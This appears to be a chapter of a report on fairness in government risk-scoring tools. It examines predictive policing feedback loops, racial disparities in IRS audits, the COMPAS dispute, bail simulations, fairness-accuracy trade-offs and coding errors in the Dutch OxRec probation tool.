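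Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home, so where users live does not show where drug crime happens. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. That still leaves about a third of the incidents, and street dealing may well be concentrated in certain areas. But home addresses would have to be a very poor guide to the location of drug crime to explain a 200-fold difference. Lum also noted that the data included reported incidents that led to no arrest, so using crime reports instead of arrests would not avoid the problem.

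### When scores decide where officials look next

Lum and Isaac then fed the Oakland records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software to predict where crime would occur. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. They recorded which squares of the city it would have marked for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

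That result reproduces the bias already in the records. To test whether that bias would grow, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols find extra crime. They added 20% to the incidents in each targeted square and put the new total into the next day's data. The forecasts for targeted squares rose steadily further above those for the rest of the city.

This was a simulation, and the 20% was an assumption. The Markup (2021) noted that it used no actual PredPol predictions, and that independent tests were rare because the companies had not released their data. PredPol also did not forecast drug crime, which Lum and Isaac chose because they could compare it with a health survey. The simulation shows what happens to an uncorrected forecast if patrols find more crime wherever they go, but not how much this happened in any real city.

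The loop can become extreme. Suppose one patrol covers two districts with the same amount of crime. Each day it goes to the district with more recorded incidents, and it finds a new incident on half its visits. If the counts start at 6 and 5, the patrol visits the first district every day, and after 100 days the counts are about 56 and 5. Ensign, Friedler and Neville (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, 2017) proved that this kind of loop arises in a mathematical model of predictive policing, with police returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report enter the records without a patrol, which weakens the loop but does not remove it.

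Ensign and colleagues also showed that an agency can stop the loop by correcting only the data that go into the software. The correction gives less weight to incidents found where a patrol was likely to be present anyway. If the patrol spends 80 days in one district and 20 in the other, it finds about 40 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Dividing each count by the share of days spent there, 0.8 or 0.2, gives 50 for both. This correction is impossible for a district that patrols never visit, so the agency has to send some patrols to places the forecast would leave out.

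The results of past tax audits can similarly skew future ones. The IRS plans new audits partly from past results, and GAO warned that this could lead it to focus on the kinds of taxpayers who tend not to answer letters.

### Random audits as a benchmark

The IRS also audits a random sample of returns every year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people underreport. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 of these random audits to evaluate the IRS's enforcement audits, which covered about 780,000 of the 148 million returns for 2014.

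The IRS does not record race, so the researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. If 12% of the population is Black, and a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the block group four times, then the odds that the taxpayer is Black are 12/88 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1. That is a probability of 77%. This calculation assumes that first names, surnames and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true.

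Probabilities blur a comparison between groups, so the researchers calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways that err in opposite directions:

- They counted each taxpayer partly as Black and partly as non-Black, in proportion to the probability. This understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability.
- They fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability, and read off the difference between 0 and 1. This overstates the gap if, within each race, people with a higher estimated probability face more audits.

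The researchers tested both conditions by matching about 2.5 million tax records to voter registrations in North Carolina, where voters state their own race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two methods' estimates. The first method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Together, the methods imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

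Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for low and moderate earners. Black taxpayers claim it more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the total gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers about three to four times as often as others. Software chose most of these returns without using race as an input, so officials were not looking at race.

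Black claimants tended to underreport more tax, but this does not fully explain their higher audit rate. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the audit rate was still higher for Black taxpayers in every band. The researchers could not have tested this without the random audits.

Elzayn and colleagues then asked which of the randomly audited claimants the IRS would have picked under different aims. For each aim, they selected the top 1.45% of this group, close to the real audit rate for claimants. They ranked the returns once by what the random audits had found, which no agency could know in advance, and once by a model's predictions.

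| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax, as found | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest credit overclaims, as found | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest credit overclaims, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the disparity depends on what the model is built to predict. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim are more common among Black claimants (about 27% of returns, against 16% for other claimants), possibly because the rules suit married parents best. An agency that looks for overclaimed credits will mostly find mistakes about children.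 The IRS's main program for selecting these returns did look for overclaimed credits, though the researchers say Congress did not require it to prioritize them over other underreporting.

Prediction errors seem to widen the gap, which was about 2 percentage points but would be 1.1 with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits. One likely cause is that birth records more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that a child is theirs.

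The study's comparison with real audits is weak because the IRS keeps its selection method confidential. The published simulations use a stand-in that relies on much the same data and produces a similar disparity. Random audits can also miss hidden income, but mostly among the rich, who cannot claim this credit. A larger, practical difficulty is that auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Pursuing total underreporting would raise the share of these more expensive audits from 3% to 93%. The added revenue would far exceed the added cost, but the IRS would need more skilled auditors or would have to do fewer audits.

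### What the IRS has done since

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. The division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 in fiscal 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. But if audits fell by the same proportion for every group, Black claimants would still be audited about three times as often as others.

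To change who gets picked for audit, the IRS planned two pilots with trained models, in addition to its new scoring model of 2024. One would replace the fixed rules altogether. The other picks claimants' business expenses for audit by post, partly to test the study's suggestion at low cost. The IRS also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers, but fathers' numbers were still often missing, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

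In September 2024 a Treasury advisory group, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), called the changes promising but could not assess them thoroughly. GAO lists all six of its 2024 recommendations as open, with replies from the IRS dated January 2025. According to *Snapshot Report*, the IRS lost a net 28% of its staff in the year to January 2026, and about a third of the revenue agents who examine financial records. Those losses make costly audits of business income harder to expand. CFO Brew reported that new audits of individuals dropped by 30% between fiscal 2024 and 2025. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) found that they still fall overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. These totals don't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

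### Scores that go out of date

Even perfectly accurate labels describe past cases. GAO found that some of the IRS's risk scores differed by sex and had not been updated since 2001, although families and work had changed. Amsterdam had a similar problem when the training data for its welfare fraud model did not match the live cases.

An outdated test can also overstate a tool's hit rate even if the tool detects fraud as well as before, because the hit rate depends on the base rate. If fraud in the first section's example fell from 2% of claims to 1%, the hit rate would fall from about 20% to 11%. An agency still quoting last year's figure would be telling its staff that flags are nearly twice as reliable as they are. The agency can correct this by regularly drawing a new random sample and recalculating the rates for each group, since the change may affect only one group.

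### Missing data and small groups

An agency that does not know who belongs to a group cannot test whether it treats the group fairly, and partial data may mislead. Suppose a minority has 1,000 honest claimants and the agency wrongly flags 100 of them. If 300 of the claimants decline to state their ethnicity, including 60 of those flagged, the measured false positive rate is 40 in 700, or 5.7%, instead of 10%. DWP's equality data has gaps like this. Inferring race from names can help, and *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) describes its use for tax deductions. But an agency can tell very little from a name and address about whether someone is disabled, so it has to ask, or survey a sample.

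Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. If four groups each contain 100 honest people, and an agency wrongly flags 10 native-born men, 30 native-born women, 30 migrant men and 10 migrant women, the false positive rate is 20% for men, women, natives and migrants alike. Yet migrant men are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as migrant women. The tax study found a similar concentration among unmarried men who claimed both the EITC and dependents, where the audit rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for others.

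Checking every combination quickly produces groups too small to measure. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows this problem in an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that puts forward job seekers for vacancies. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022, but only 285 involved people recorded as non-binary or other. The agency shortlisted ten of these (3.5%), compared with 11.9% for men. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but with only ten cases the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 6%. The audit also reports that none of the 285 reached an employer, but this is weak evidence because only one or two would be expected to even at the rate for Spanish candidates. Pooling several years or deliberately sampling more of a small group would give firmer answers.

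### Disparities outside the model

At Barcelona Activa, as in risk scoring, software narrows the options and people decide, although the agency does not produce risk scores. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns it into keywords and filters. A commercial platform called TalentClue searches the database and returns a list of profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist by hand, and the employer chooses from it.

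Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so the final results looked fair to them, but Galdón-Clavell found gaps at earlier stages. The agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men for full-time jobs, while the rates for part-time jobs were nearly equal. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the candidates matched to vacancies but under 15% of those shortlisted. That drop came after the match, so a test of the search software alone could have missed it.

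These gaps do not show that the analysts discriminated. The data contained nothing on qualifications or experience, 24% of records were missing gender, and the audit does not establish whether the candidate pool, the platform or the analysts caused the gaps. Its significance tests may also overstate the certainty, because one person can appear in many pairings.

An audit's findings would also have depended on its date. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. A lower overall rate would by itself shrink the gap in percentage points, but on these rough figures women's chance of being shortlisted also rose relative to men's, from about 70% of the men's rate to nearly 90%.

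Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether they did, which keywords they used, or which profiles the search left out. To find the source of the gaps, the agency would have to log each search and rejection, and TalentClue would have to disclose how it ranks people.

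## Simulations on past cases: what fairness costs in accuracy

Researchers usually estimate how much a fairness criterion would reduce accuracy by simulating decisions on past cases. They fit a model to some closed cases, apply a new decision rule to the rest, and count how many decisions would have changed and how many crimes or missed court dates would have followed. This is inexpensive and lets them compare many rules on the same people. But any faults in the records carry over into the results, and the method assumes that officials would follow the rule.

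### One threshold in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) first worked out the best rule for a court that cares only about preventing violent crime and limiting detention. As in Long's argument, the threshold depends on how much worse a violent crime is than a detention. If preventing one violent crime justifies detaining five people, the court gains by detaining anyone whose risk is above 20%, whatever their race, so the best rule is a single threshold.

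The same is true if the number of jail places is fixed. A court that detains a white defendant with a 15% risk and releases a Black defendant with a 25% risk could prevent 0.1 more crimes on average by detaining the Black defendant instead. Fairness constraints usually require the court to leave some such pairs as they are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule with equal detention rates or equal false positive rates generally needs a different risk threshold for each race.

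To estimate the loss of accuracy, they used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored. They fitted their own model to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. It left out race and predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Every rule they tested detained 30% of defendants, and they compared each with a single risk threshold for all defendants.

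| Constraint | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (statistical parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

In a court with 1,000 defendants and 300 jail places, the first constraint would jail 51 lower-risk people in place of 51 higher-risk ones. The single threshold also has a drawback, because it would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

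These estimates are rough. The count covers two years, much longer than most defendants wait for trial, so it includes crimes that pretrial detention would not have prevented. The estimates are averages over 100 random splits of the data, published without a margin of error. Crimes are also measured by arrests, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that policing distorts records of serious violence less than records of minor offences.

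### Bail in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared a model with judges using 758,027 bail decisions from New York City. Judges there decide whom to release by predicting who would fail to appear in court, and the model also predicted this. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call the task challenging even for experienced judges.

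Selective labels are the main obstacle, because nobody knows whether the people in jail would have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Some judges release far more people than others, and defendants are assigned to them almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers use the model to select 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, using only recorded outcomes. In this test, using the model required only about half as many extra detentions as the strict judges made to achieve the same reduction in missed court dates.

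The test can only add detentions, so it provides no evidence about people whom even lenient judges jail. For their main estimates, the researchers ranked all defendants by risk and filled in the missing outcomes from released people with similar records. Jailing the same number of people, but choosing them by score, would have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. Both figures are too high if the people in jail were riskier than released people with similar records, as in the earlier example of defendants with no relative to stay with.

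The results on race are more encouraging than Broward's. Black defendants made up 49% of all defendants and 57% of the people the judges jailed. Ranking by risk alone would have raised their share of those jailed to about 60%. When Kleinberg and colleagues required equal release rates for every racial group, missed court dates still fell by 23.0%. That is about 2% more missed dates than under ranking by risk alone, whereas the same kind of constraint raised violent crime by 9% in Broward.

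A rule can also look racially fair because it is compared with judges whose own decisions were unfair. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate average risk by race. They attributed two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York to the disparate impact of the decisions, and the remaining third to differences in risk. A rule that reproduced the judges' racial gap would therefore preserve a good deal of unfairness.

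### Would judges follow the rule?

Both simulations assume that a court would apply the rule in every case, but judges can override a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If that pattern holds generally, a court that adopted the New York model but let judges override it would probably get less than the simulated gain.

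The other assumption is that judges are only trying to prevent the predicted outcome. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may know that the defendant is the only person looking after her children. Kleinberg and colleagues checked one version of this worry, that judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates. In their simulations, crime fell in every category, including violent crime. They could not check for aims that the data did not record.

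The economist Ashesh Rambachan instead estimated, from the same number of New York decisions, that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This figure is a minimum share of judges, though Courthouse News misread it as a 20% gain in accuracy from using an algorithm. The result is much more cautious than the headline estimates, and Rambachan stressed that whether an algorithm would do better depends on what the system is for.

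### Four programmes with almost no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that could help or inspect only a limited number of cases:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health outreach to the 500 people most at risk of returning to jail.
- San José, California, had too few inspectors to check all its apartment buildings for serious safety violations every year.
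- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- In a hypothetical programme built on public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, staff would help 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded.

The researchers measured accuracy by the hit rate among the cases selected, and fairness by the ratio of catch rates between groups. They chose catch rates because the main harm in a programme that helps people is missing someone who needs help. To equalise these rates, they gave each group its own threshold while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on data from a later one, as an agency would have to.

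Before the adjustment, the catch rate in Johnson County was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The adjustment brought the two groups close to parity, and the hit rate changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings. More elaborate methods did not help. Choosing the best model separately for each group worked worse for Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up only 11% of the data, probably because a model that looks best on a small group often does so by luck.

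### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different units. Suppose 160 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for violence if released, and a single threshold detains 300 people, including 90 of the 160, and releases the other 70. A 9% rise in violent crime then means about 6 more crimes, and the share of detainees who would have been arrested for violence falls from 30% to 28%. On this second scale, which Rodolfa and colleagues used, the fairness constraint with the largest effect in Broward might reduce accuracy by about 2 percentage points. That is still more than they found, but it is much closer to their result than a comparison of "9%" with "negligible" suggests.

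The rest depends on how many people a constraint swaps and how much their risks differ. In this example, 51 swaps lead to 6 more crimes, so the people released are on average about 12 percentage points riskier than those who replace them. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that swaps reduce accuracy less when places are scarce, because the cutoff is then so high that people just below it are also likely to need help. El Salvador could support about 3% of the students in its data, whereas the Broward rules detained 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues also think a constraint would reduce accuracy more if a model predicted much less well for one group than for another. They tested neither explanation directly.

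The studies also equalised different measures, false positive rates in Broward and catch rates in Johnson County, so neither shows how much accuracy its county would have lost by equalising the other measure. The method of adjustment explains less of the difference between their results, since both teams set separate thresholds for each group after training their models.

Flawed labels can make any of these estimates wrong. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 20%, but police records make it look like 30% because officers patrol his street more heavily. Another defendant's risk is correctly recorded as 25%. If a fairness constraint leads a court to detain the second defendant instead of the first, the person detained appears to be 5 percentage points less risky, but is really 5 points more risky. If the records instead understated the first defendant's risk, the constraint would reduce accuracy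 by more than estimated.

### The trade-off as a frontier

An agency can plot each possible rule as a point on a graph, with errors or crimes caught on one axis and the gap between groups on the other. The best points form the Pareto frontier, where the agency cannot improve on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose a benefit agency can check 400 of 1,000 claims, 500 from each of two groups. In group A, 150 claims each have a 70% chance of containing an error, and the claims in the next four batches of 50 have chances of 66%, 60%, 54% and 50%. In group B, the claims in the four riskiest batches of 50 have chances of 70%, 46%, 40% and 30%. All the other claims are low-risk.

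| Threshold, group A | Threshold, group B | Share flagged, A and B | Gap | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% and 10% | 60 points | 255 |
| 54% | 46% | 60% and 20% | 40 points | 253 |
| 60% | 40% | 50% and 30% | 20 points | 246 |
| 66% | 30% | 40% and 40% | 0 | 231 |

Closing the first 20 points of the gap added 2 errors, the next 20 added 7, and the last 20 added 15. An agency that considered only closing the whole gap or leaving it as it was would see a total of 24 added errors, and might miss that it could close the first 20 points with only 2.

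*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that thresholds of this kind, set separately for each group, make up the frontier for a wide range of fairness measures. The frontier's position depends on how risk is distributed in each group, how much the agency values each outcome, and which fairness measure is used. It does not depend on whether engineers adjust the data, the training or the finished scores. A new technique can bring an agency closer to the frontier that its existing information allows, but not past it. The paper also gives an example in which a trained model learned to apply separate thresholds even though the protected characteristic was left out of its inputs.

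Their proof also shows that, under some fairness measures, the best rule for a group selects the people with the lowest probability. If an agency had to equalise hit rates, for instance, it might meet the target by checking the least suspicious claims in one group and ignoring the most suspicious. A rule can therefore lie on the frontier and still treat individuals unfairly.

### When there is little to give out

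Scarcity also affects how large a disparity looks. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compared two ways of allocating a public service. In a ranked system, an agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. In a weighted system, each category gets a fixed share of the places. They showed mathematically that relative gaps between groups can become very large in a ranked system when places are few. For example, if 40% of one group and 1% of another receive help, and extra money adds one percentage point to each, the gap is still 39 points, but the first group goes from 40 times as likely to get help to about 20 times.

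Moon and Guha used the shelter population of a large North American city as an example, assuming that only 5% would receive permanent housing. Under a ranking that put families before single adults, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would be housed. An official might regard that difference of 1.1 percentage points as trivial, but a non-refugee would see that refugees were 26% more likely to be housed. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% reduced that advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha chose that split arbitrarily, and their model does not measure who needs housing most, so it cannot show how much narrowing the gap would divert housing from those people.

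Having few places may therefore widen relative gaps, but if Rodolfa and colleagues are right that many people near the cutoff are in need, correcting those gaps may also take little accuracy away. An agency with few places has good reason to test a correction before assuming that it would reduce accuracy too much.

### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

Better information about the cases can shift an agency's frontier, whereas changing the thresholds moves the agency along it. Suppose new records help the benefit agency sort the 150 group B claims that it had scored at 46%, 40% or 30%. Now 50 of them have a 76% chance of containing an error, 50 have a 30% chance and 50 have a 10% chance. The expected number of errors among the 150 is still 58. But with a gap of 40 points the agency now catches 268 errors instead of 253, and with a gap of 20 points it catches 256 instead of 246. The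 frontier does not move at a gap of zero, because the agency would check all 150 claims anyway.

Throwing information away has the opposite effect. A tool that gives everyone in a group the group's average risk can do this and still pass a calibration test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that uses the group average only for white defendants, whose average risk of 20% is below the court's detention threshold of 30%. The court never detains a white defendant, but it detains Black defendants scored at 40%.

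Predicting a better target changes how both accuracy and fairness are measured. In the tax study, ranking returns by total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits reversed the racial disparity. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes a model that predicts convictions instead of arrests, so that a wrongful arrest does not count as reoffending. But convictions still miss crimes that police never solve.

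## Audits of criminal justice scores in use

Audits examine scores that officials already use, whereas simulations test rules that no court has adopted. Some audits track what happens to the people scored, and others check whether the software does what its designers intended.

### COMPAS in Broward County

The jail in Broward County, Florida, had most people it booked answer a COMPAS questionnaire. Software from Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10 and labelled them low, medium or high risk. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Judges elsewhere saw COMPAS scores at sentencing, and Wisconsin's supreme court allowed this, with warnings, in 2016.

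*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016), a ProPublica investigation, reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. A medium or high score counted as a flag. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains the method. The reporters used Florida's public records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court records up to 1 April 2016 by name and date of birth. A check of 400 random cases found errors in 3.75%. For most of the analysis, the label was a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

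| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Hit rate | 63% | 59% |

The last row is the share of flags that proved correct, though Larson and colleagues presented it as COMPAS's error rate. They also compared defendants of the same age and sex whose criminal records were similar both before and after scoring. Among these, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score, and 77% more likely on a separate score for violent crime. Only 20% of the people flagged for violence were later arrested for a violent crime, but such arrests are rare, so even a much better score would have produced many false alarms.

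### The replies

Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* that the score was about equally accurate for both races and that a flag was about equally likely to be right. Three researchers outside the company, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reached a similar view from ProPublica's own data, while saying that they were not endorsing COMPAS. They found these rates of new arrest:

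| COMPAS category | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS risk category had roughly the same chance of arrest. The small differences suggest that COMPAS, if anything, slightly understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

The two sides were describing the same flags. Flores and colleagues put the base rate at 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. For 1,000 Black defendants, ProPublica's error rates then imply 374 correct flags and 216 wrong ones, a hit rate of 63%. For 1,000 white defendants, they imply 203 correct and 140 wrong, a hit rate of 59%. Because the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, Chouldechova's identity shows that the two groups cannot have both equal hit rates and equal error rates.

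Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the two scores for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. But they acknowledged that Broward did give the scores to defendants awaiting trial, so ProPublica was right to test them on that group. If the scores suited that group badly, that was a further problem for the county. Their objection to counting medium scores as flags without also trying the higher cutoff is stronger, because the higher cutoff would have lowered both false positive rates, though not necessarily the ratio between them.

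Their most important objection was that a difference in average scores is not evidence of bias. Under established standards for psychological tests, the test for bias is whether a given score predicts the same outcome in each group. The objection also applies to ProPublica's comparison of otherwise similar defendants. That comparison groups people by whether they were arrested later, which nobody knew when COMPAS scored them, and two people who were not arrested may have started with different risks. But the testing standards don't address Hellman's question about how a court weighs its mistakes, so they don't settle the matter either.

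Neither side's figures suggest that COMPAS is a strong predictor. Larson and colleagues reported that, given one defendant with a new arrest and one without, the 1-to-10 score ranked the pair correctly about 66% of the time. Northpointe's own study had described 70% as the usual standard for satisfactory accuracy. The scores were also clearly miscalibrated by sex, which got much less attention than race. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men had a new arrest within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it.

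### A mistake in ProPublica's data

Three years later the economist Matias Barenstein reported an error in ProPublica's published files in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). A defendant scored in June 2014 had less than two years of records by April 2016, so he did not belong in a two-year study. ProPublica dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. Barenstein found that this wrongly left 998 people in the file of 7,214 and raised the two-year base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

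The false positive rate did not change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest. The share of missed cases barely moved. Hit rates changed because they depend on the base rate. Assuming the catch rate and false positive rate stayed the same, the correction lowers the overall hit rate from 61% to about 52%. Flores and colleagues used the same data, so the rates they calculated for each COMPAS category are probably too high as well.

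The mistake therefore does not overturn ProPublica's main finding that Black defendants who were not arrested again had been flagged about twice as often as white defendants who were not. Northpointe and Flores et al. showed that this gap does not mean COMPAS applied a stricter standard to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same measured risk. Both findings use arrests as the label, so neither shows how well COMPAS predicted actual offending. Neither side showed whether judges would have been fairer without the score.

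The error also matters outside this dispute because researchers have tested many fairness methods on ProPublica's data. Barenstein lists the Broward simulation by Corbett-Davies and colleagues among the studies that used the data.

### Two facts and a crowd

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted recidivism better than untrained people. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants. The descriptions gave age, sex, the current charge and past offences, but not race. Participants guessed whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years, and learned after each guess whether they were right.

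Twenty people predicted whether each defendant would reoffend. Their majority vote was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants. The crowd's false positive rate was 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, while COMPAS's was 40% and 25%. The crowd produced a similar racial gap even though it used no secret formula and did not know the defendants' race. Such a gap is expected when base rates of reoffending differ by race and age and past record provide most of the predictive information.

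Dressel and Farid fitted a model with only two inputs, age and number of past convictions. It was right 66.8% of the time, about the same as COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than 130 questions. This is a strong argument against buying a proprietary score, because anyone could read and check the two-input model. But it is weak evidence that either model is good, because at Barenstein's corrected base rate of 36.2%, a rule that never flagged anybody would have been right 63.8% of the time.

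The crowd's success also depended on immediate feedback. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and found that people did worse than algorithms without it. Judges usually work without such feedback too, since they rarely find out what happened to the people they released.

### PATTERN in federal prisons

ProPublica had to request records and match them by hand, but Congress requires regular testing of PATTERN, the federal prison tool. The Bureau of Prisons uses this points table to score prisoners' risk of returning to crime within three years of release. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners in the two lowest risk categories can use credits earned in prison programmes to leave earlier. Men and women have separate points tables, which avoids the mistake Broward made in scoring women.

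The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, publishes reviews of PATTERN. Its December 2021 review found that PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones, and underpredicted violent reoffending for some of the same groups.

This is a failure of calibration, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. As in Long's example of a miscalibrated score, a single cutoff for early release can keep Black men in prison who are less likely to reoffend than some of the white men it releases. PATTERN's general and violent scores err in opposite directions, so lowering every Black prisoner's score by the same amount would correct the general score but make the violent one worse.

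### Crime forecasts in Plainfield

Place-based forecasts are harder to audit, because companies rarely release them and a patrol may prevent the crime that the software predicted. The Markup, a news organisation, avoided both problems in Plainfield, New Jersey, which had bought forecasts from Geolitica (formerly PredPol). *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with the crimes people reported to the police. Each forecast was for a type of crime in a small area during a particular shift, and the comparison included only forecasts for places that police had not patrolled.

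Fewer than 100 of the forecasts matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a hit rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

These figures would make it hard to justify sending an officer to a marked square expecting to find a crime. But they don't show that the forecasts were worse than chance. Suppose a town has 600 squares and one burglary a day. A square picked at random would have a burglary on about 0.17% of days, so software with a hit rate of 0.5% would do three times as well. A fair test would compare the forecasts with random squares and with a plain map of last year's crimes, which costs a police force almost nothing.

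The forecasts probably had little effect in Plainfield. A police captain told the reporters that the department had hardly used the software, if at all, and had dropped it for that reason.

### Swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service

An auditor can also find serious faults without following up the people scored. Since 2018, Dutch probation officers have had to complete a tool called OxRec whenever they advise prosecutors or judges on a suspect or convicted person. It estimates the chance of any reoffending and of violent reoffending within one and two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted the model to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. In February 2026, the Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the probation service, which used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year, had never run it correctly.

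The inspectors read the program code and found that it swapped two formulas, one for prisoners and one for people who were not in prison. This raised the scores of people outside prison and lowered those of prisoners. The code also treated prisoners held for less than six months as if they had not been in prison, but for them the two mistakes cancelled out. A third error gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the score for general reoffending, so drug users scored lower than they should have.

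The Dutch service also made two deliberate choices that caused problems. It left out migration background, which the original model included, to avoid direct discrimination. Instead of refitting the model, it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, for which the Dutch validation study had no data. Officers could not record a psychosis, so people with one got a lower score than the designers intended.

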